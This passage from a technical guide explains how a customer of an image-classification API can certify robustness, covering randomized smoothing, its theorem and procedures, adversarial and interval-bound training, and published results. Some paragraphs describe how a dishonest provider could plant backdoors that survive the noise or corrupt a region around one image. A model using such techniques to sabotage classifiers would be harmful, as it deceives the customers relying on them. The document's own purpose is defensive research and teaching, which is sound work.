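Webb and colleagues designed their method for much rarer failures, which plain sampling would miss. It scores how close each noisy copy is to being misclassified, for example by the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The method keeps the closest copies, makes new random variations of them that are at least as close, and repeats the process until some copies are misclassified. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the estimated probability of failure. If each of twelve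 stages keeps a tenth of the copies, the estimate is one in a trillion.

If the method finds a wrong label, the customer has proof that the API's label is not constant. If it finds none before the estimated probability of a wrong label falls below a preset limit, it treats that probability as zero, which is a statistical conclusion and not a proof. The method needs scores for the competing classes, so it gets little usable information from a service that returns only labels or leaves out low scores.

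### A new classifier around the API

If the customer takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, adversarial density (the share of surrounding points that get the wrong label) matters more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Baluta and colleagues compare two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial example further away but mislabels most of the points around the image. The second has an adversarial example closer by but labels most of the surrounding points correctly, so the vote returns the right label only with the second classifier.

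The vote is a new classifier, and the argument about a single altered label no longer applies to it, because relabelling one image barely changes the share of votes for "cat". When the noise is Gaussian, the vote shares also change gradually as the image changes, even if the API's labels change abruptly. Randomized smoothing uses this to turn the vote shares into a certified radius. As *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, direct certification of a given classifier depends heavily on how smooth that classifier is, while smoothing works for any classifier. The customer has to estimate the vote shares from samples, so there is still a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

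The certificate holds even if the provider is dishonest, as long as the API answers each query independently of the others. In the signature construction, random noise would normally scramble the signature and disable the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a similar form of averaging and proved, without any assumption about the model, that it makes the output stable against small changes to the input. They needed assumptions about the true labels only to show that the averaged classifier stays accurate, which a customer can check on test images.

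A provider who knows how much noise the customer adds can get around this protection by designing a backdoor that needs a larger change to the image, and can use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. The customer could add more noise, but enough noise would make the classifier useless on ordinary pictures.

A dishonest provider can also target one image by corrupting the labels of the whole region around it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Nearly all the noisy copies of the image then get the same wrong label, and the overall accuracy hardly changes. The certificate would still be true, since the label is constant near the image, but the certified label would be wrong.

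One proposed defense removes backdoors without detecting them. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. After many repetitions with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right. Every query is effectively random, so nobody could have corrupted the relevant ones in advance.

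Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers and other models, using only query access. For each input, they query random points from the whole range of inputs and compute the answer from the results, whereas smoothing queries only points near the input. This requires knowing how the answers at distant points are related. Their proofs cover cases where the true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of binary inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

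Photographs are not known to fit any of these descriptions. Even if they did, the basic method for linear functions would magnify errors in proportion to the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the model would have to be accurate to about 0.00000003 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 0.1.

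## Randomized smoothing: certifying by a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g, which labels an image x by a vote over f's answers to noisy copies of x. For an API customer, f is either the API alone or the API plus anything the customer puts in front of it, such as a denoiser.

Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defence, under the name PixelDP, and Li and colleagues then proved a larger certified radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can support, which is larger than both earlier ones.

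### The smoothed classifier

The noise is Gaussian. For each number in the image, the user draws a separate random amount from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it. The standard deviation of that curve is the noise level σ, and about two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and σ. At σ = 0.25, a colour value typically moves by tens of grey levels out of 255, so the noise is easy to see. In symbols,

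g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here N(0, σ²I) is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every entry. The probabilities are defined over all possible noise, so the user can only estimate them from a sample.

The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against. On a 224-by-224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, whereas certificates typically cover a distance of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small deliberate one. The attacker must also choose the alteration before the user draws the noise, so they cannot tailor it to particular noisy copies.

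### The theorem

The formula for the certified radius uses the standard bell curve, which has a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from it falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse, which gives the z for a given probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

Suppose that f gives the leading label to a share of at least pA of the noisy copies of x, and gives every other label to a share of at most pB, with pA at least as large as pB. Then g gives the leading label to every image x + δ for which the ℓ2 norm of δ is less than

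R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Most users apply a simpler version. All the other labels together have a share of at most 1 − pA, so no single one can have more than that. The bell curve is symmetric, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equal to −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The radius is positive only if pA is above 50%. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.06 when pA is 60%, 0.32 when it is 90%, and 0.58 when it is 99%.

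The simpler version gives the same radius as the full formula if all the remaining votes go to one rival, which Cohen and colleagues found much more typical than an even spread. When the votes scatter, its radius is much smaller or it gives none. For example, if "cat" has 45%, "dog" has 30% and the rest is split among many labels, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.05 and the simpler one gives none.

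### Why the label cannot change within the radius

The noisy copies of a picture x form a cloud of points around x, in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The noisy copies of an altered version, x + δ, form a cloud of the same shape, shifted by δ. Suppose the user knows only that f labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". In the simplest case, with two labels, the proof has to show that f also labels more than half of the shifted cloud "cat".

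Cohen and colleagues do this by looking for the worst possible f, which is the classifier that labels 90% of the original cloud "cat" but as little of the shifted cloud "cat" as possible. If even that classifier labels more than half of the shifted cloud "cat", the real f must too.

The worst f labels as "cat" a set of points that contains 90% of the original cloud and as little of the shifted cloud as possible. We can build this set by computing a ratio for each point z, its density in the shifted cloud divided by its density in the original one. We then add points in order of increasing ratio, up to the cut-off t at which the set contains 90% of the original cloud.

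No other choice gives a smaller share of the shifted cloud. Suppose the designer swaps some points below the cut-off for points above it that cover at least as much of the original cloud. The discarded points covered at most t times that amount of the shifted cloud, and the new ones cover more than t times that amount, so the share of the shifted cloud goes up. This is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to design tests that tell two distributions apart.

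For two Gaussian clouds the ratio is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The position of z enters only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. All points at the same distance in that direction have the same ratio. The worst f therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and labels everything on the side away from the alteration "cat". Mathematicians call each side of such a boundary a half-space.

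Only the position along δ now matters, so a problem in 150,528 dimensions has become a problem in one. Along that line, the original cloud is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. The "cat" side holds a share pA of it if the boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(pA). The shifted cloud is the same curve centred on ‖δ‖, and the share of it on the "cat" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The share of votes guaranteed to "cat" shrinks as the alteration δ grows and reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 90%, an alteration of size 0.2 leaves "cat" with at least 68% of the votes, and one of size 0.32 may leave it with only half.

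With more than two labels, the proof repeats the argument for each rival. In the worst case, the rival's share pB of the original cloud lies in a half-space on the side towards the alteration. Its share of the shifted cloud then grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leading label stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula.

The half-space classifier also shows that the formula gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. For any alteration δ longer than R, some half-space classifier produces the same shares at x but changes the winning label at x + δ. Real base classifiers are usually not this worst case, so the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g returns the same label everywhere, yet the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

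*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives another proof, based on a Lipschitz constant. An API customer cannot find such a constant for the API's own scores, but smoothing creates one that the customer knows in advance. If s(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that get a given label, then Φ⁻¹(s(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier. A perturbation δ can therefore lower the leading label's value by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise a rival's by at most the same amount, which gives the same radius.

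The conversion through Φ⁻¹ gives a larger radius because it accounts for how fast the vote share can change, which is fastest near one half and slower near 0 or 1. The steepest possible slope is about 0.4/σ. At σ = 0.25, a certificate based on that slope alone would give a 90% share a radius of 0.25, while the theorem gives 0.32.

### Any base classifier, even a malicious one

The proof uses only the vote shares of f. Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for "any deterministic or random function", and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the "black-box" property that lets users apply smoothing to any classifier without modifying it. The noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, which an image file cannot store. The user can clip and round the values before sending the image, because those steps become part of f.

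How useful a certificate is depends on the vote shares. An unmodified API usually classifies noisy copies poorly because it was trained on images without such noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) concludes that smoothing in practice needs a base model that copes with noise. A poor vote gives a small certified radius or no answer, but it does not make a certificate false.

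The guarantee covers a malicious provider only if the API answers each query independently, following the same rule throughout. Suppose the API tosses a coin at the start of each batch of queries and answers "cat" to the whole batch if the coin lands heads and "dog" if it lands tails. Each answer has a 50% chance of being "cat", but a user who sends 1,000 noisy copies in one batch sees a unanimous vote and computes a large radius. The next batch, for a slightly altered picture, may be unanimous for "dog". An API that detects a series of similar pictures and repeats its first answer would cause the same problem, even if the provider meant no harm. If the provider updates the model, f changes and old certificates no longer apply.

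The proof also requires the user to count every noisy copy, including any that the service may refuse or return without a label because they are too noisy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs. If 90% of the remaining copies are labelled "cat", only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled "cat", and the proof applies to that 9%. Entering 90% in the formula gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25, but the label may change well inside that radius.

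The user can still get a valid certificate by calculating each label's share of all the copies. Here "cat" has 9% and its rivals have at most 1%, so the full formula gives about 0.12. Dropping a copy because the connection failed does not invalidate the certificate, as long as the failure was unrelated to the picture.

### PREDICT: a label or no answer

Cohen and colleagues give one procedure, PREDICT, for labelling an image and another for certifying it. To run PREDICT, the user chooses the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies n and the failure probability α.

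1. Make n copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Send every copy to f and count the votes for each label.
3. Take the two labels with the most votes, and call their counts nA and nB.
4. Calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as nA to nB would be, in either direction, if both labels were equally probable.
5. If that probability is at most α, return the label with the most votes. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label.

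With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two labels, PREDICT returns a label only if the split is at least 67 to 33. The chance that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α. Even when the label matches g(x), it may be wrong about the picture, because g makes mistakes.

On ImageNet, with a network trained on noisy images and σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The extra copies raised the share of correct answers only from 65% to 69%, because g was wrong about most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained.

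An attacker can exploit abstention. An alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot change g's label, but it may reduce the leading label's share to just over half of the votes, and PREDICT will then often abstain. In content moderation, this could send many pictures to human reviewers even though every certificate holds.

### CERTIFY: a label and a radius

CERTIFY takes the same inputs, plus a smaller number of copies n₀ for an initial guess.

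1. Send n₀ noisy copies of x to f and note the label with the most votes.
2. Send n new noisy copies to f and count the votes k for that label.
3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on the label's true vote share that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).
5. Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the guess and 100,000 for the count, with α = 0.001. Certifying an ImageNet picture with these settings took 110 seconds on one graphics card, whereas PREDICT took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

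Using new copies in step 2 prevents a bias. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have a true share of exactly one half. If the user chooses "cat" before counting these copies, the lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. If the user counts them first and then picks whichever label is ahead, luck in favour of either label produces a false certificate, so the risk doubles. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because the procedure almost always abstains in step 5 if the guessed label's true share is below one half.

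For the lower bound, Cohen and colleagues used a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It rules out a value for the true share as too low if that value would give k or more votes out of n a probability of α or less. The lower bound is where the remaining values begin.

Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that Clopper and Pearson's bound is slightly too cautious. Votes come in whole numbers, so the actual error rate is usually below α. Voráček brings it to exactly α by adding a random number to the calculation, which makes the certified radii a little larger.

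The failure probability α limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate over many runs, but it does not give the odds that a particular certificate is wrong. Someone who certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001 should expect at most about ten false certificates, with no way to tell which they are.

The user also has to fix n before starting. If 1,000 votes fall just short of the desired radius, the user cannot simply add another 1,000 and recalculate, because the first calculation has already used up the permitted error α. Voráček solves this by dividing α among several checks in advance. In one version, the user recalculates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on votes, allowing an error of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on. These errors add up to no more than α however long the user continues, so the user can safely stop at any check.

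### A worked example

Suppose that a user certifies a picture with σ = 0.25, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. The initial guess is "cat", and 930 of the 1,000 new copies also get "cat". The observed share is 0.930, but the user may have been lucky. If the true share were 0.9016, the chance of 930 or more votes would be 0.1%, so the lower bound is 0.9016. The radius is

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9016) ≈ 0.25 × 1.291 ≈ 0.323.

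If only 600 copies get "cat", the lower bound is 0.5511 and the radius is

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.5511) ≈ 0.25 × 0.128 ≈ 0.032.

| Votes for "cat" out of 1,000 | Lower bound on the true share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.616 |
| 930 | 0.9016 | 0.323 |
| 600 | 0.5511 | 0.032 |
| 549 or fewer | 0.5 or less | None (abstain) |

With 930 votes, g's label stays the same even if an attacker changes about 6,700 of the picture's numbers by one grey level each. With 600 votes, the limit is about 65 numbers. The radius is a tenth as large, which allows a hundredth as many changes of the same size because the ℓ2 norm adds up squares.

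The allowance for luck removes a larger share of the radius when the vote is close. Using the observed shares directly would give radii of 0.369 for 930 votes and 0.063 for 600, so the lower bound reduces the radius by about an eighth in the first case and half in the second. More copies would recover part of this loss and raise the maximum possible radius, which is only 0.616 for a unanimous vote of 1,000.

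PREDICT and CERTIFY can give different results. If "cat" gets 450 votes, "dog" gets 300 and other labels share the remaining 250, PREDICT returns "cat", because chance would almost never produce such a large lead over "dog". CERTIFY abstains because "cat" has less than half of the votes.

### Choosing the noise level

For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the picture, so the vote share usually falls. The picture with 930 votes had a lower bound of 90% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, a lower bound of about 74% would give the same radius, and a higher bound would give a larger one.

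Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 ImageNet images, training a separate network for each noise level. The table shows certified accuracy, which at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
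| σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

A customer who cares only about alterations below 0.5 should choose σ = 0.25, although its three-point lead over σ = 0.5 is within the sampling error for 500 images. A customer who needs a radius of 2 has to accept a classifier that correctly labels fewer than half of even the unaltered pictures. The zeros appear because 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

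*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers test the same three noise levels. The paper's system uses a much stronger classifier but shows the same trade-off. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was 82.8% in the setting that did best at a radius of 0.5, and 60.0% in the setting that did best at a radius of 2.

Larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a base classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, it halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a picture with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the radius. But brightening every pixel by one grey level also has twice the ℓ2 norm on the larger picture, so the larger radius covers no more brightening than before.

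The user has to apply the same noise level σ to every picture, because the proof compares two clouds of the same width. If σ depends on the picture, as it does when the user tries several levels and keeps the one with the largest radius, an altered version may get a different σ, and the theorem no longer covers the change.

### When someone may already have altered the picture

Most customers who worry about attacks get their pictures from other people, so the certified radius is centered on the picture they received, not the original.

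Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers often describe certificates misleadingly. A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. People tend to read it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the current label is right. If an attacker has already turned a "cat" into a "dog", the altered picture can get a certificate for "dog", and the nearest picture with a different label may be the original. Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that votes 75% for the same label on every picture, and so certifies all of them without recognising anything.

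A certificate for a received picture therefore covers the original only if the alteration was smaller than the radius. If the radius is 0.323 and an attacker altered the picture by 2, the customer learns nothing about the original. The customer cannot tell from the radius how large the alteration was, and so needs some other reason to believe that alterations are small.

Cullen and colleagues accept this conditional guarantee, but conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification technique can currently provide. That is too pessimistic for customers who have a realistic limit on the attacker, because they can measure certified accuracy at that limit on labelled test pictures.

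An attacker who sees the certified radii knows which distances are not worth searching, so a customer who runs a smoothed classifier for other people should return the label and keep the radius private.

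## Defences that need training access, and why smoothing an unmodified API gives little

Randomized smoothing accepts any base classifier, but it gives a large certified radius only if that classifier correctly labels nearly all noisy copies of an image. Researchers usually achieve this by training the classifier on noisy images. The other main defences also change the model's weights, so an API customer cannot apply any of them to the provider's model.

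Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's scores are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the unmodified training images, while each defence lowers a different quantity.

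### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective of adversarial training as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as all those below some ℓ∞ norm. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the defence. Training alternates between them:

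1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of a training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image has left the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

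A customer could approximate the gradient in step 2 with many queries, as attackers do. But step 4 changes the model, which a customer can't do through queries.

If the search in steps 2 and 3 always found the worst allowed change, a low loss would be a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They accept that isolated, much worse points could still exist. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, their network's measured accuracy was 46% against the strongest attacks they tried, but a better attack could lower it.

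### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation uses arithmetic to cover every allowed change to an image at once, so it doesn't need to search for the worst one. It starts with a range of values for each pixel, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, so the method does the same to both ends of the range. At the last layer, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the starting ranges can alter the label.

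*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) trains a network with these ranges by giving the true class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, then lowering the cross-entropy of this worst case. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone, then gradually increases the allowed distance and raises the weight of the worst-case loss to half of the total.

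The result is a proof about the network itself, with no voting and no failure probability. According to *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022), the share of test images that pass is a provable lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) similarly defines the method as finding sound lower bounds on the gaps between the true class's score and those of the other classes.

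The bounds can be very loose because the method doesn't track how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons compute a + b and a − b from the same a and b. Their ranges are 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between 0 and 0.8. The true difference is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Errors like this build up over many layers.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can make a network's bounds tight, although they may be weak for networks in general. Their largest verified model classified a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that nobody had made a method of this kind work on full-size ImageNet. They compared smoothing with one such method, by Wong and colleagues, on smaller images with the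 same small network, and found that smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the other method's training, which constrains a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

Even checking an existing model this way, without retraining it, requires its weights, because every step of the arithmetic uses them.

### Training for the vote

Noise augmentation is the simplest way to prepare a classifier for smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same level σ later used in the vote, and keeps the correct labels. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers this way, following Lecuyer and colleagues. The objective is the average loss on noisy images, so an existing training program needs very little change.

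Training a base classifier on noisy images prepares it for random noise, but does not prepare the smoothed classifier's vote for deliberate changes to an image. SmoothAdv, the method in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, also trains against deliberate changes. It looks for a change that worsens the smoothed classifier's prediction, adds noise to the changed image and trains the base classifier on the result.

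The attack has to target the smoothed classifier rather than the individual noisy copies. Suppose there are only two copies, and one alteration leaves the correct label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 on them, while another leaves it with 0.3 on both. The average loss is 4.7 for the first alteration and 1.2 for the second, so maximising the average loss would favour the first. But the second does more harm to the smoothed classifier, because it leaves an average probability of 0.3, compared with 0.45 for the first. SmoothAdv therefore averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues took the logarithm first and was not effective.

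Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, because it does not train the network to classify noisy images. A provider could therefore train its model to resist known attacks, and the model could still be a poor base classifier for a customer who wants to apply smoothing.

The SmoothAdv paper also tests an attack that uses no gradients. The attack uses the classifier's answers to noisy copies of an image to estimate which changes to the image would mislead it. In principle, this works even if the answers are labels without scores, but the attack was weak in the paper's tests, probably because the estimates varied too much. A customer could run this attack against an API, but could not train the model on the adversarial images it found.

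Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, dropped the attack altogether and trained the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. Vote counts are unsuitable for this, because a small adjustment to the weights usually changes no vote and so gives the training nothing to follow. MACER uses the average probability of each label over the noisy copies instead. Its loss for one image is

−log p + λ × max(T − R, 0),

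where p is the average probability of the correct label, R is the radius that the smoothing formula gives for the average probabilities, T is a target radius and λ sets how much the radius matters. The second term applies only if the smoothed classifier already labels the image correctly. It vanishes once the radius reaches the target, which also keeps the training stable, since the formula becomes extremely steep as a probability approaches 1.

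Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet with the same network, ResNet-50. At σ = 0.5 the certified accuracies were:

| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| SmoothAdv | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% |
| MACER | 64% | 53% | 43% | 31% |

SmoothAdv loses some accuracy on unaltered images but gets better results at large radii, while MACER does better at small ones. Training at σ = 0.25 on four graphics cards took 54 hours with noise augmentation, 118 with MACER and 193 with SmoothAdv. A company that sells image classification could afford any of the three for a network of this size.

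### What each defence needs and what a customer has

In the table, "yes" means that a method needs this kind of access. The scores and labels are those that the classifier returns.

| Method | Training data | Weights | Gradients | Scores | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interval bounds on an existing model | No | Yes, to read | No | No | Yes |
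| Training with interval bounds | Yes | Yes, to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise augmentation | Yes | Yes, to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothAdv | Yes | Yes, to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MACER | Yes | Yes, to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothing without training | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **What an API customer has** | Own images only | No | No | Some, from some services | Yes |

A customer who can only query the API can use just one of these defences, smoothing without training. Having plenty of labelled images doesn't help, because the other defences require control of the weights.

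Custom training, in which the customer uploads labelled images and the provider trains a classifier on them, could narrow the gap. A customer could approximate noise augmentation by uploading noisy copies along with the originals, but this would be weaker than the usual version, in which the training program can draw new noise each time it uses an image. SmoothAdv and MACER would also require a different loss, which a customer cannot change by uploading images. Before paying, the customer would need to know whether the service accepts very noisy images, whether it cleans them up before training and whether the loss is adjustable. The training would produce a new classifier for the customer's own labels, without making the general service any more tolerant of noise.

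### Smoothing a classifier that nobody trained for noise

To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the base classifier must give the same label to at least 97.7% of noisy copies. Even a radius of 0.25 requires 84%. An ordinary classifier rarely reaches such agreement, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the number of dimensions.

When Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 is added to an image in 150,528 dimensions, nearly every noisy copy lies at a Euclidean distance of about 97 from the original, whereas in one or two dimensions many copies would land close to it. The noisy copies therefore hardly overlap with ordinary photographs, and there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only on photographs to label them correctly.

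Salman and colleagues measured the effect by smoothing standard networks with no other change. On ImageNet they used a ready-made ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10 a 110-layer network that they had trained in the usual way. For comparison they list the same architectures after Cohen and colleagues' noise augmentation. Each cell gives the certified accuracy, with the accuracy on unaltered images in parentheses:

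| Dataset and training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 32% (49%) | 4% (12%) | 2% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| ImageNet, with noise | 62% (70%) | 52% (70%) | 45% (62%) | 39% (62%) | 34% (62%) | 29% (50%) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7% (10%) | 3% (9%) | 0% (9%) | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) |
| CIFAR-10, with noise | 59% (77%) | 45% (77%) | 31% (65%) | 21% (65%) | 18% (45%) | 13% (45%) |

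The figures for the noise-trained ImageNet network are up to six points higher than those Cohen and colleagues published, but that difference is small compared with a gap of 48 points at a radius of 0.5. Whether the classifier was trained on noise at all matters much more than the choice of training method. At the same radius, SmoothAdv and MACER gained seven or eight points over plain noise augmentation in Zhai and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.25.

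The percentages in parentheses show that smoothing causes most of the loss in accuracy even without an attack. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed but otherwise unmodified ResNet-50 labels only 12% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. A customer who smoothed such a classifier would get wrong answers or none for the rest, and a guarantee for only 4% of all pictures.

Each row combines results from different noise levels, because Salman and colleagues report the best result for each radius and the best level varies. The unmodified network's accuracy on unaltered images drops from 49% to 12% between the first two columns, which only a change of noise level can explain. A customer has to choose one level and so cannot get both the 32% and the 4%. At the level that gives the 4%, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 cannot exceed 12%. The noise-trained network reaches both 62% and 52% with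 one noise level.

Smoothing the unmodified ImageNet network certifies no images at radii above 0.75. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius at σ = 0.25 to about 0.80. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, and the network classified almost no images correctly under that noise.

The CIFAR-10 results are even worse, partly because noise of a given strength hides more of a small picture. The ten classes are equally common, so a network that gave every noisy picture the same label would be right 10% of the time. The unmodified network does no better than that at the two smallest radii, so its 7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 may not reflect any recognition.

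Commercial services have the same weakness. In a post on Microsoft's website, Salman and colleagues write that smoothing a public API directly gives poor predictions and poor guarantees, for the same reason. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that Google's service labelled a picture of a gazelle "mammal" and "gazelle", but its top label became "ecosystem" after they replaced about 10% of the pixel values with extreme ones. Strong enough Gaussian noise also changed the answers every time. A vote among noisy copies could be nearly unanimous for a vague label such as "ecosystem". The certificate would then be valid, but of no use to someone who wanted to know which animal was in the picture.

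### Whether larger models cope better

A stronger classifier might tolerate enough noise without any special training. Salman and colleagues' results for three sizes of network, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, give some support for this at small radii:

| Network | Ordinary, radius 0.25 | With noise, radius 0.25 | Ordinary, radius 0.5 | With noise, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18% | 47% | 1% | 36% |
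| ResNet-34 | 26% | 50% | 2% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 32% | 62% | 4% | 52% |

At a radius of 0.25, the extra layers helped the ordinary and noise-trained networks about equally. At 0.5, they added 16 points to the noise-trained networks but only three to the ordinary ones, so size alone did not make up for the lack of noise training in this range.

All three networks are small by 2026 standards, and current services may use models trained on far more varied pictures. The 4% score may not apply to such a model, but its general ability does not establish that it tolerates noise. Nie and colleagues attacked commercial models, but their results do not settle the question because they tested deliberate changes rather than random noise.

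A customer can test a particular service by adding noise with σ = 0.25 once to each of 500 labelled pictures and counting how many the API labels correctly. Suppose it gets 30% right. A picture with a certified radius of 0.5 needs the right label on at least 97.7% of its noisy copies. If a share q of the pictures met that condition, they alone would bring the average to at least 0.977q, so q can be at most 0.30/0.977, or about 31%. Apart from sampling error, that is a ceiling on the certified accuracy at this radius, and the real figure could be far lower. A low result therefore rules out plain smoothing. If the result is high, it is worth making the much larger number of queries needed for actual certificates.

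### Who does the training

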